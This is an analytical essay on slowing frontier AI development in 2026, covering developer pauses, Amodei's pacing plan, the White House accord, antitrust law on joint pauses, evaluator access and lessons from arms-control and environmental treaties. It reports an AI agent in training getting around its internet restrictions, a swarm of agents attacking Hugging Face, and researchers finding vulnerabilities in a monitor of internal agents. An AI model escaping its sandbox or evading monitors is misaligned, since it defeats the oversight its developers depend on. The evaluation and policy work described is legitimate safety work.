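OpenAI had to stop a second time after an agent in training got around the limits on its internet access on 20 September and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would also pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could use tools, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

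Neither company waited for a rival to stop first, so competition doesn't always prevent a developer from slowing down alone. But this was the easiest kind of restraint, because a model that attacks other companies exposes its own developer to lawsuits and lost customers. The pauses show that developers will stop to fix a problem that is already hurting them. They are much weaker evidence that a developer would give up months of progress to reduce a danger that falls mainly on others.

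### A letter, an essay and three replies

In June, OpenAI opposed leaving the pace of AI to "any one lab, company, or special interest group" and wanted democratic governments to decide the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The employees' statement of 28 July, *Pacing the Frontier*, also asked the US government to act, by supporting an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026).

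The signatories included senior executives, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. But it asked for the means to slow down if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). It did not commit any company to slowing down, so even a company that wanted to go at full speed could have endorsed it.

In an essay of 12 September, Amodei asked for slower development now and gave two reasons for changing his mind. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build the next ones. Second, the attack on Hugging Face had shown him what a large group of misbehaving agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could be able to take over the entire internet.

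He says he did not want to slow down in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, and researchers can study how they go wrong. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps:

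1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step on its own, but the second requires cooperation from rival developers. According to Holland & Knight, Amodei suggests that developers could agree on checkpoints, so that a model able to break into software at a certain rate would have to pass set safety tests before they developed it further. They could also limit the computing power they use for training, or how far they let AI improve AI.

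Some of these limits would be hard to check. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* points out that, from outside, a data centre training a new model looks like one answering users' questions. The evaluators come first in the plan partly because someone inside the company could tell the difference.

Altman replied the same day that he agreed on the need for pacing and that OpenAI would also admit evaluators, the step in the plan that a company can take alone. Musk wrote "Dario is right" but promised nothing specific. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed publicly. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. In their replies, none of the three said how much anyone would slow down.

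### What the White House accord asks for

President Trump rejected calls for regulation within days of the essay and called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX". But on 29 September, he and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

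Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight. Each company monitors its models and should, in particular, make sure they don't unintentionally hack into systems. A team inside the company checks whether the controls work, and an independent auditor or evaluator checks them again. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

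The accord therefore extends part of Amodei's first step to companies that had not offered it, including Meta and Nvidia. But it names no common auditor or testing method, and none of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." An auditor who only checks whether a company's own controls work as intended has the same limited job as auditors in the chemical industry.

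The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord doesn't protect them from competition law, because it can't suspend a statute and customers can sue without the president's consent.

### Why agreeing to slow down may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms, an approach called the rule of reason. But they treat a few kinds of agreement, including agreements to limit output, as illegal per se, which means they condemn the agreement without hearing any justification. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products, so a court might refuse to consider whether it made anyone safer.

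Safety might not be an accepted defense under the rule of reason either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI developers because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall on people outside the transaction, but he doubts that a company's lawyers would want to spend years in litigation to find out.

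The risk depends on the design. Felstead takes as his example a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it, and the others stop work on similar models. There are three main versions:

- Each developer decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure. This carries little legal risk because nobody has agreed to anything.
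- Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. This is easier to defend than a direct agreement, though one company's failed test still holds back another company's product.
- The developers sign an agreement with each other. This is the most exposed.

Commitment, notification, verification and penalties make a pause more likely to hold, but Felstead points out that a plaintiff would also use them to prove that an unlawful agreement exists. Successful cartels monitor their members carefully, and a pacing agreement would have to do the same in public.

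Antitrust law can turn the developers' stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. In the earlier stag hunt, with risks of 30 and 40 per cent, each developer expects 50 if both are careful and 40 if it races against a careful rival. Suppose that agreeing to be careful exposes each to expected legal costs of 15. Each then gets only 35 if both agree to be careful, so it does better by racing even if it trusts its rival. If both are careful without an agreement, they avoid the legal costs and get 50 each, but each must be at least two-thirds sure that the other will be careful, without having asked.

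An expected cost of this size is plausible, since successful private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers some protection, though Holland & Knight considers it only partial. The Act requires courts to apply the rule of reason to joint research, and partners who notify the government in advance risk paying only the actual losses. Rivals could rely on it to study together how to make models safe, but not to promise each other to build their next models later, because such a promise isn't joint research. Holland & Knight similarly distinguishes rivals who agree to slow down collectively from rivals who invest jointly in safety research while each sets its own timetable.

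### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI (Musk's company, also called xAI) and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They argue that the companies agreed to slow down, mostly through the statements of 12 September, and so reduced the value of the subscriptions. They cite the July employees' statement as evidence that the coordination began earlier (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

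The plaintiffs' lead lawyer says AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control safety. The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down on its own, or ask the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption, but they object to rivals who "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability".

Whether this is good advice depends on why developers are racing. If racing is against a developer's own interests, each can slow down alone, and the plaintiffs' rule does the public no harm. If the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, the plaintiffs' rule would allow only unilateral restraint, which self-interested companies won't choose. Regulation would then be the only lawful way to slow the race.

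The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* expresses the same suspicion as the plaintiffs. Like David Sacks, it argues that heavy regulation would favour large companies over newcomers. Amodei says that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This makes the plan attractive to companies that might otherwise refuse, but cartels attract members in the same way, by letting everyone hold back without losing ground to the others.

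Amodei had asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin giving the public confidence in its safety. They disagree less than it seems. Altman was right that a company needs no waiver to admit evaluators or improve its security, since it can do both without consulting its rivals. Talking with rivals about how fast they should all develop AI is riskier.

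Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an antitrust exemption. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had already opened an inquiry into the agencies' guidance on collaboration between competitors, and clearer guidance could help a little. Felstead's cleanest solution is a law that requires every developer to stop at certain thresholds, because companies that obey the law are not conspiring. Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, outlined such a law, but Congress had not passed one.

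SpaceXAI tried to separate its part of the lawsuit and take it to arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). In November the judge refused to separate the company from the other defendants (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That ruling doesn't settle whether publicly agreeing with an essay amounts to an agreement to restrict output. The companies' replies to the essay contained no dates, limits or penalties, which should help their defence but also made the replies of little use as a pacing agreement.

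### Evaluators with company laptops

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun its first step, giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. The six METR employees have company hardware, office space, and access to internal systems similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, they can publish their findings without prior approval, subject to limited redactions.

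METR is allowed to say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, which makes it harder for Anthropic to withhold bad news by claiming it is confidential. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes two lower levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, conduct narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish them.

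One employee of METR and one of Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to defeat the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. They found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's summary of 22 October. The test was useful, and OpenAI let them publish the results, but three weeks of testing falls short of the permanent access that Altman promised.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complains that the companies have not fully delivered the promised employee-like access, because they want to protect their intellectual property and find the arrangements expensive and annoying. The American Conservative questions the evaluators' independence. METR gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Anthropic also uses the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator and, according to the magazine,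 is paying it $1 billion over five years. Anthropic's own criteria for independence exclude evaluators who hold equity in the company or depend on it financially, and a contract of that size makes it hard to judge whether Accenture is financially dependent.

These doubts matter for pacing as well as safety. If a rival doesn't trust the evaluators, their reports won't make it more willing to slow down.

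### Six weeks that nobody outside could see

In his November essay, Amodei revealed that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. The delay, which no accident had prompted, was at least six weeks, from November to January, and Anthropic would extend it if necessary. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company mainly wanted time to protect its model weights and make the model behave as intended more reliably.

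It moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to security and safety, with more than 100 other employees to follow, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller research projects continued and would make up some of the lost time. Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period before using any model that advances the frontier to help make later models more capable.

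This goes further than stopping after an accident, but it is hard to verify. Tech Trenches points out that no outsider saw the original schedule or will see when training begins, and that Anthropic decides when its security is good enough. The company kept releasing products in the meantime. The 14-day rule also exempts safety work, and Anthropic decides what qualifies.

One good reason to believe the delay happened is that Anthropic had already disclosed it to investors in October. It wrote in the prospectus for its stock market listing that it had postponed pretraining a new model by more than a month, and a false statement there could bring legal penalties. Securities law therefore gives rivals some reason to believe a competitor's announcement in this case, although it was not written to slow down AI.

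Part of the delay also served Anthropic's own interests. Stolen model weights would help its competitors, so a developer has reason to improve security even in a race. The time spent on the model's behaviour is better evidence of restraint for the sake of others, though a badly behaved model can hurt its developer too.

### Small steps alone, large steps together

According to METR's figures, the length of software tasks that AI can complete by itself doubles about every four months. If one developer waited and made no progress while a rival kept to that trend, the gap between them would grow as follows.

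| Measure | Length | How much longer the rival's tasks could become | State of play, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait before a new model may help build the next | 14 days | 8% | Anthropic adopted it alone |
| Delay to pretraining | 6 weeks | 27% | Anthropic adopted it alone |
| Longer wait before a new model may help build the next | 60–90 days | 41–67% | Amodei wants a law for all developers |
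| Pause on training the most powerful models | 6 months | 183% | No developer paused when a 2023 open letter asked all of them to |

*Calculated from a doubling time of four months. A developer that continues other research loses less.*

These are upper limits, because no developer stops work completely during a wait. Even so, Anthropic took the steps that required less sacrifice alone, and is waiting for rivals or a law before taking the others. We should expect this if competition limits restraint without making it impossible. It also fits the less flattering explanation that the companies like to look careful and will make modest sacrifices to do so. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to see whether the companies accept the longer wait once it binds everyone.

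In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause alone. By September it was calling for the whole industry to slow down, and by late October it had also decided to delay its own next model. Amodei ran the company throughout, and no new American rule required developers to slow down, so neither his lasting traits nor a new rule can explain such a quick change.

The most obvious change was in what developers believed about the danger. Amodei gives faster progress and the attack on Hugging Face as his reasons, and Altman said after the attack that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". In the one-shot models, a higher perceived risk can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt even if the players and rules stay the same.

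But Anthropic's incentives had changed as well. By September it was preparing to sell shares and, in Karpf's view, winning the race. A leader has more to gain when everyone slows down, because its rivals have less chance to overtake it. In February, Anthropic had said it wouldn't pause without a significant lead. Its willingness to slow down may therefore depend as much on its position as on its view of the danger, and Amodei's explanation of his own motives isn't enough to establish whether it does.

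Amodei describes one incentive that favours caution, a "race to the top" in which companies compete to be seen as responsible. When new recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If so, the employees' July statement gave companies a reason to respond, because it showed them what the people they want to hire care about. This is Amodei's account of his own strategy, though, and thezvi suspects that some candidates cite safety because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. thezvi adds that a company which stays in front to set a good example also encourages others to race for superintelligence. Amodei doesn't think reputation is enough, and wants a law that would require risk assessments before training and before release, and let a regulator block dangerous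 models.

The companies also responded differently to the same competition and the same laws. Anthropic delayed a model, OpenAI promised evaluators, and Musk's response was three words long. The companies differ in their leaders' characters, their market positions, and the accidents they have had, and there are too few companies to separate the effects of these differences.

The replies of 12 September should also have changed what the leaders expected of each other. In the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where racing and pacing can both last, a believable announcement by each side might be enough to move them from racing to pacing. The leaders set no common limit in the weeks that followed. Perhaps they didn't believe each other, or didn't think the danger great enough to justify a limit. But their customers sued them within a week, and any sensible lawyer would then have advised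 them not to discuss the pace of development with a rival. A narrow antitrust waiver would help to show which explanation is right, because companies that still failed to agree could no longer blame the law.

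## What treaties between states have achieved

Governments can make agreements with each other freely, while rival companies may need an antitrust waiver before they can agree to slow down. But usually no court can force governments to comply. Even so, more than 250,000 treaties exist, and researchers have studied enough of them to give some idea of where they work.

### Which treaties had an effect

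*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviews 224 quantitative studies of treaties between more than two countries and pools the results of the 82 with better methods. Treaties on trade and finance consistently did what governments had intended. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average.

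A few treaties may have backfired. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour, according to *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman. They suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, since they face few consequences for breaking them. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a trade treaty, was associated with less child labour.

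The team compared four features that might hold countries to their promises in treaties outside trade and finance. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. Only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, seemed to help. This resembles the laboratory finding that showing players each other's contributions does little unless they can also punish each other.

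The study's protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, already included plans to compare treaties by enforcement and policy area. That makes a chance finding less likely, but it doesn't establish that enforcement was the cause. Governments choose which treaties to join, and those that intend to keep a promise have less to fear from penalties. Treaties with sanctions might therefore attract countries that would have complied anyway.

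Poirier told Nautilus that treaties between fewer than about five countries also seemed to have more effect than those with very many members, though he added that small groups may already be like-minded. An AI agreement could begin with two countries, the United States and China, but they are not like-minded.

An average of such different treaties probably doesn't mean much. To put trade flows and human rights on one scale, the study converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is normally the estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. A treaty that raises trade by 2 per cent, with a standard error of 0.5, would score 4. One that reduces torture by 20 per cent, with a standard error of 10, would score only 2, despite making a much larger difference. Economists have plenty of data on trade, which tends to reduce standard errors and may explain some of the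 advantage of trade treaties.

An average can also hide individual successes, and a treaty may show no measurable effect because it has been studied too little, as Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge. Treaties meant to prevent wars are especially hard to assess, because when no war happens, we don't know whether there would have been one without the treaty. The review also covers only treaties between three or more countries, so it leaves out most of the nuclear agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, the closest precedent for an agreement between the United States and China.

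### Promising what one would have done anyway

Research on whether states comply with treaties is more encouraging than research on whether treaties change anything. In the early 1990s, Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes argued that states generally comply and that sanctions contribute little to this. They thought most breaches happen because a treaty is ambiguous, a government lacks the means to carry it out, or social and economic conditions have changed. They therefore recommended better ways to settle disputes, financial and technical help, and more transparency. They argued that sanctions are mostly a tool great powers use against weak countries and can start a long exchange of retaliation.

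Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accept that states mostly comply with treaties, but they do not accept that enforcement is unnecessary. They compare states to a school orchestra that rehearses less but still makes few mistakes because it has switched to easier music. States also choose which promises to make, and rarely spend years negotiating a treaty they expect to break.

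The most important measure of a treaty is therefore its depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. SALT II, a 1979 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, wasn't very deep. It allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent, so both sides could have complied fully while continuing much of the arms race.

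Downs and colleagues use a model of two countries that each charge tariffs of 100 per cent. As they agree to larger cuts, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. The threat of two rounds of retaliation can sustain a 5 per cent cut, but even permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. If states could not punish each other, we should expect shallow treaties and excellent compliance, which is roughly what Chayes and Chayes observed.

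The history of trade fits the argument that deeper cooperation requires stronger enforcement. Under GATT, a country accused of breaking the rules could veto the ruling against it. When governments agreed to deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also created the World Trade Organization, which authorises retaliation unless every member objects. But governments that had become keener on free trade might have wanted both, so this doesn't show that the deeper cuts required stronger enforcement.

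Oil tankers are a better test, because the rule changed while the industry stayed much the same. From 1954 to 1978, an international agreement limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, and they discharged between 3 and 30 times the legal amount. Regulators then required separate tanks for ballast water, and compliance became almost perfect even though the tanks were expensive. Inspectors could see whether a ship had the tanks, which supports Chayes and Chayes on transparency. But ports could also detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Since violations became easier to see at the same time as ships faced detention, we can't say how much each contributed.

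Some breaches of naval treaties were plainly deliberate, because the countries could have built smaller ships. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 let countries convert battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but two American conversions came closer to 36,000. One Japanese cruiser was 20 per cent larger than Japan had announced.

Chayes and Chayes may still be right about many ordinary breaches, such as a poor country's failure to meet an environmental standard. Their advice is less useful for an agreement to pace AI, which would be deep by this definition if developers and governments would otherwise race. Poirier and Hoffman do report that treaties had larger effects when researchers measured from signature than from ratification or entry into force, which seems to favour persuasion over enforcement. They think negotiating and signing may change governments' attitudes.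 But the same pattern would appear if governments sign treaties when they are already about to change course.

### What inspectors might see

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states often refuse inspections that could detect secret cheating, because inspections thorough enough to reassure a rival would also show the rival how to attack them.

In their model, one state might build new weapons, and the other might respond by attacking or building weapons of its own. If they make a deal, the first state promises not to arm and the second rewards it with a better settlement of their disputes. For the deal to work, inspections must be likely enough to catch cheating that they deter it, but they must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit the information than keep the deal.

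Suppose the disputes are worth 200 in total. A war now would give the inspecting state 120 and the other state 60, and destroy the remaining 20. If the other state acquired its new weapons, it could get 190. Each round of trying to acquire them lowers its payoff by 1 and has a 10 per cent chance of success, and both states have a discount factor of 0.9. By Coe and Vaynman's formulas, inspections that reveal no other secrets must catch at least 55 per cent of attempts in the round they happen for the deal to hold. If inspections do reveal other secrets, the deal fails once they raise the inspecting state's payoff from war from 120 to more than about 128.

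If the weapons become easier to build, so that an attempt succeeds 15 per cent of the time, inspectors must catch 91 per cent of attempts, and the deal fails once the inspecting state can expect more than about 122 from war. Inspections must therefore be more thorough while revealing less. This is discouraging for AI if a secret project could quickly produce a decisive system.

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three periods, using archives, memoirs and other historians' work.

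| What states tried to limit | Could rivals detect cheating without inspectors? | Would inspectors have seen other secrets? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large warships between the world wars | Yes | None needed | Limits on size and tonnage |
| Armies and air forces between the world wars | No | Yes | No agreement |
| Iraq's weapons programmes, 1990–2003 | No | Yes | War |
| Missiles in fixed silos, SALT I (1972) | Yes, by satellite | None needed | Limits on launchers |
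| Medium-range missiles, talks of 1980–83 | No | Yes | No agreement |
| Medium-range missiles, talks of 1985–87 | No | Few | Treaty with inspections |

*Cases described by Coe and Vaynman.*

In the interwar period, Britain feared that inspectors would reveal how weak its forces were. France might then have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it. Spies could easily count battleships under construction, so the naval treaties didn't need inspectors. But some ships exceeded the treaties' size limits, which shows that counting wasn't enough to enforce those limits. Downs and colleagues cite a historian who thinks the United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations.

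Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors at the palaces and security offices where they might learn how to reach Saddam Hussein. The United States was trying to overthrow him, the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams, and the organisation that had hidden the weapons programmes also protected him from assassination. Many American officials took the obstruction as proof that he was hiding weapons. They misread the reason for it, but understandably, since Iraq had hidden such programmes before and planned to restart them once sanctions ended.

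The arms races in these cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure measures the importance of the cases, not the share of failures caused by fear of inspection. Coe and Vaynman chose the cases to cover different times and weapons, not at random, and they can't rule out that some negotiations would have failed for other reasons.

Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that meaningful arms control is impossible because the United States wants to preserve the existing international order and its adversaries want to change it. Coe and Vaynman's model, which allows for hostile states, implies that a state's aims don't matter if its rival can see any cheating and respond at once. The superpowers also made agreements while remaining hostile, so "impossible" is too strong.

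Those agreements didn't require peaceful motives either. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) argues that the superpowers used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance, which both feared could lead to war. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) describes how the Nixon administration pursued disarmament, stability and American advantage together when it negotiated the 1972 treaty on missile defences. A leader who wants to win may therefore accept limits if they also serve that purpose.

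### Ozone and carbon

Environmental treaties don't involve military secrets, but countries can still free ride on them. Suppose ten countries each decide whether to stop making a harmful gas. A country that stops gives up 3 units of value, and each of the ten, including that country, gains 1. Each country is therefore 2 units worse off if it stops, whatever the others do, although each would be 7 units better off if all ten stopped than if none did.

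Now suppose the countries that stop form a treaty and refuse to trade with the others, and each lost trading partner lowers a country's payoff by 0.5. If seven of the other nine have joined, the next country loses 3 by joining (the 2 from before, plus 1 for two lost partners) and 3.5 by staying out. If only six have joined, it loses 3.5 by joining and 3 by staying out. The trade ban has changed the game from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt, in which joining is better only if enough others join.

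But the same ban fails if stopping costs 6 instead of 3. Even when all nine others have joined, the last country loses 5 by joining and only 4.5 by staying out, though all ten would gain 4 each if they all stopped. If stopping costs only 0.5, each country stops without any treaty.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited the gases that destroy the ozone layer, had several advantages. It barred members from trading the controlled gases with non-members, chemical companies could develop substitutes at moderate cost, and rich countries later paid poorer ones to switch. The economist Scott Barrett gives the trade restrictions much of the credit for bringing almost every country into the treaty.

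The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 was meant to limit greenhouse gases, which come from fossil fuels that were used throughout the economy and had no comparably cheap substitute. It had no trade restrictions. A country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall, plus 30 per cent, in the next period, but it could escape this penalty by leaving. The United States never ratified the protocol, and Canada withdrew.

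It's less clear how much the Montreal Protocol changed at first. Downs and colleagues quote Barrett's 1994 judgement that it may not have increased global net benefits much more than countries would have without cooperating. They add that most of the emissions cuts came before ratification. On that view, the early treaty resembles the example in which stopping costs only 0.5. But these assessments date from the mid-1990s, and since then countries, including poorer ones that had much less reason to act alone, have phased out nearly all the controlled gases.

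Leaders' attitudes don't explain well why the United States joined the Montreal Protocol on ozone but not the Kyoto Protocol on climate. Ronald Reagan's administration generally disliked environmental regulation but supported the ozone treaty. Bill Clinton's was much more sympathetic to regulation, and it signed the Kyoto Protocol but never submitted it to the Senate, which had already voted 95 to 0 against accepting limits that spared developing countries. Kyoto's costs were high and it exempted rivals, whereas the ozone treaty's costs were low. Countries also didn't have to trust each other much before joining the Montreal Protocol, because they could see who else had joined and would lose trade if they stayed out.

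### Germ weapons and missiles

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned an entire class of weapons but provided no inspectors. A country that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 an accidental release of anthrax from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed at least 60 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

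The United States had already given up biological weapons on its own in 1969, because Nixon's advisers thought they were of little military use to a country with nuclear weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention therefore required little change from it. The Soviet Union would have had to abandon a programme it wanted, and it kept the programme because the convention gave it little reason to stop. With no effective penalty for breaking the rule, each government's compliance depended on whether it already wanted the weapons.

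Mistaken beliefs may have contributed too. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet programme who later defected, recalled that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were also continuing their programme in secret. Inspections might have corrected that belief, though a government determined to have the weapons could have ignored the evidence.

The negotiators could not simply have added inspectors, because germ weapons need only small laboratories, which look much like those that make vaccines. Diplomats drafted an inspection system in the 1990s, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would endanger military and commercial secrets without reliably catching cheats. This is the problem in Coe and Vaynman's model, and inspectors in an AI laboratory could face a similar one.

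Medium-range missiles were also hard to monitor, because satellites could lose track of their mobile launchers at night. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections of almost any missile site at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they didn't want Soviet inspectors in their own factories either.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 eliminated all American and Soviet land-based intermediate-range missiles. In the second round of talks, the Americans proposed continuous access to a single production site, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. The negotiators judged that this system would catch enough violations, although the Soviet Union might still hide some.

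The leaders didn't have to trust each other completely before they signed, and Reagan liked to quote the Russian proverb "trust, but verify". The proposed inspections had become narrower, but the Soviet leader had also changed, with Mikhail Gorbachev taking power in 1985. Coe and Vaynman report that the Soviet leadership came to believe the military was resisting inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence, a view that didn't require more trust in American intentions. Because the leader and the proposed rule changed at about the same time, we can't tell whether Gorbachev's predecessors would have accepted the narrower inspections, or whether he would have accepted the original ones.

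## What governments have agreed on AI

No treaty limits how far or how fast anyone may develop AI. Governments have instead issued non-binding declarations. In 2026 the United States and China also agreed to hold regular talks about AI's dangers and to warn each other of accidents. Their leaders claimed to have agreed on more than this.

### Declarations that nobody can break

In November 2023, at Bletchley Park, Britain hosted the first of a series of international AI summits. The governments there declared that the most advanced models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The United States and China both signed, but they did not both sign another summit declaration until 2026.

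| Summit | Who signed | Who refused | What they promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | No major AI power | To study the risks of advanced models together |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, including the United States | China | To work on shared thresholds for severe risk |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China | The United States and Britain | To make AI open, inclusive and sustainable |
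| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China | No major AI power | To cooperate voluntarily and spread AI's benefits |

In Paris, the American vice-president, JD Vance, warned that too much regulation could kill the industry. Britain complained that the declaration was vague about global governance and neglected national security. But even the countries that signed all four declarations didn't have to restrict any developer, and nobody inspects what they have done since. They can comply easily because the declarations require so little, as with the shallow treaties that Downs and colleagues describe.

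The main exception is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024 and binds the countries that ratify it. It protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but doesn't cover national security. The Biden administration signed it, but a signature alone doesn't bind the United States, and China hasn't signed.

### From nuclear weapons to "joint guardrails"

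President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, met in Lima in November 2024. The White House reported that they had agreed on the need for humans to control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This didn't change United States policy, which already required human control, and it's hard to imagine either leader wanting to hand that decision to a computer. Still, each country might have feared that the other would automate its forces to strike faster, and a public statement could ease that fear a little.

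Regular talks proved harder to keep going. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, but they held no second round before Biden left office.

Trump restarted the discussion in 2026. After he visited Beijing in May, Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "promising", while DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* called the promise of the new dialogue channels uncertain.

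When Xi came to Washington in September, the United States and China established an AI dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements side by side. They are almost identical, but the White House called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while China's State Council called it AI. The White House claimed that the leaders had agreed on the new name. Beijing replied only that it respected the American wording, according to Al Bayan's *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي*.

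US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the plans in more detail on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He also warned against illusions about their differences.

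Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, for about an hour, at an Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The next day Trump announced that they would introduce "joint guardrails", although he had previously insisted that regulation would help China (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). In Shenzhen he had told reporters that safeguards "at least on a minimal basis" would be a good thing. When they asked what that meant, he said he and Xi hadn't discussed definitions (iDNES.cz, *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*, in Czech).

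Bessent was more specific, telling CNBC that both leaders wanted a person to take part in every military decision an AI system makes, and that neither would let AI be "autonomous for major military actions". The Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted by Rediff (2026), reported that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI "under human control". That wording is compatible with Bessent's account, but also with much weaker ones.

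| Subject | Did both governments publish it? | Washington's account | Beijing's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | Yes, in September | Next exchange "by November" | Next exchange "in November" |
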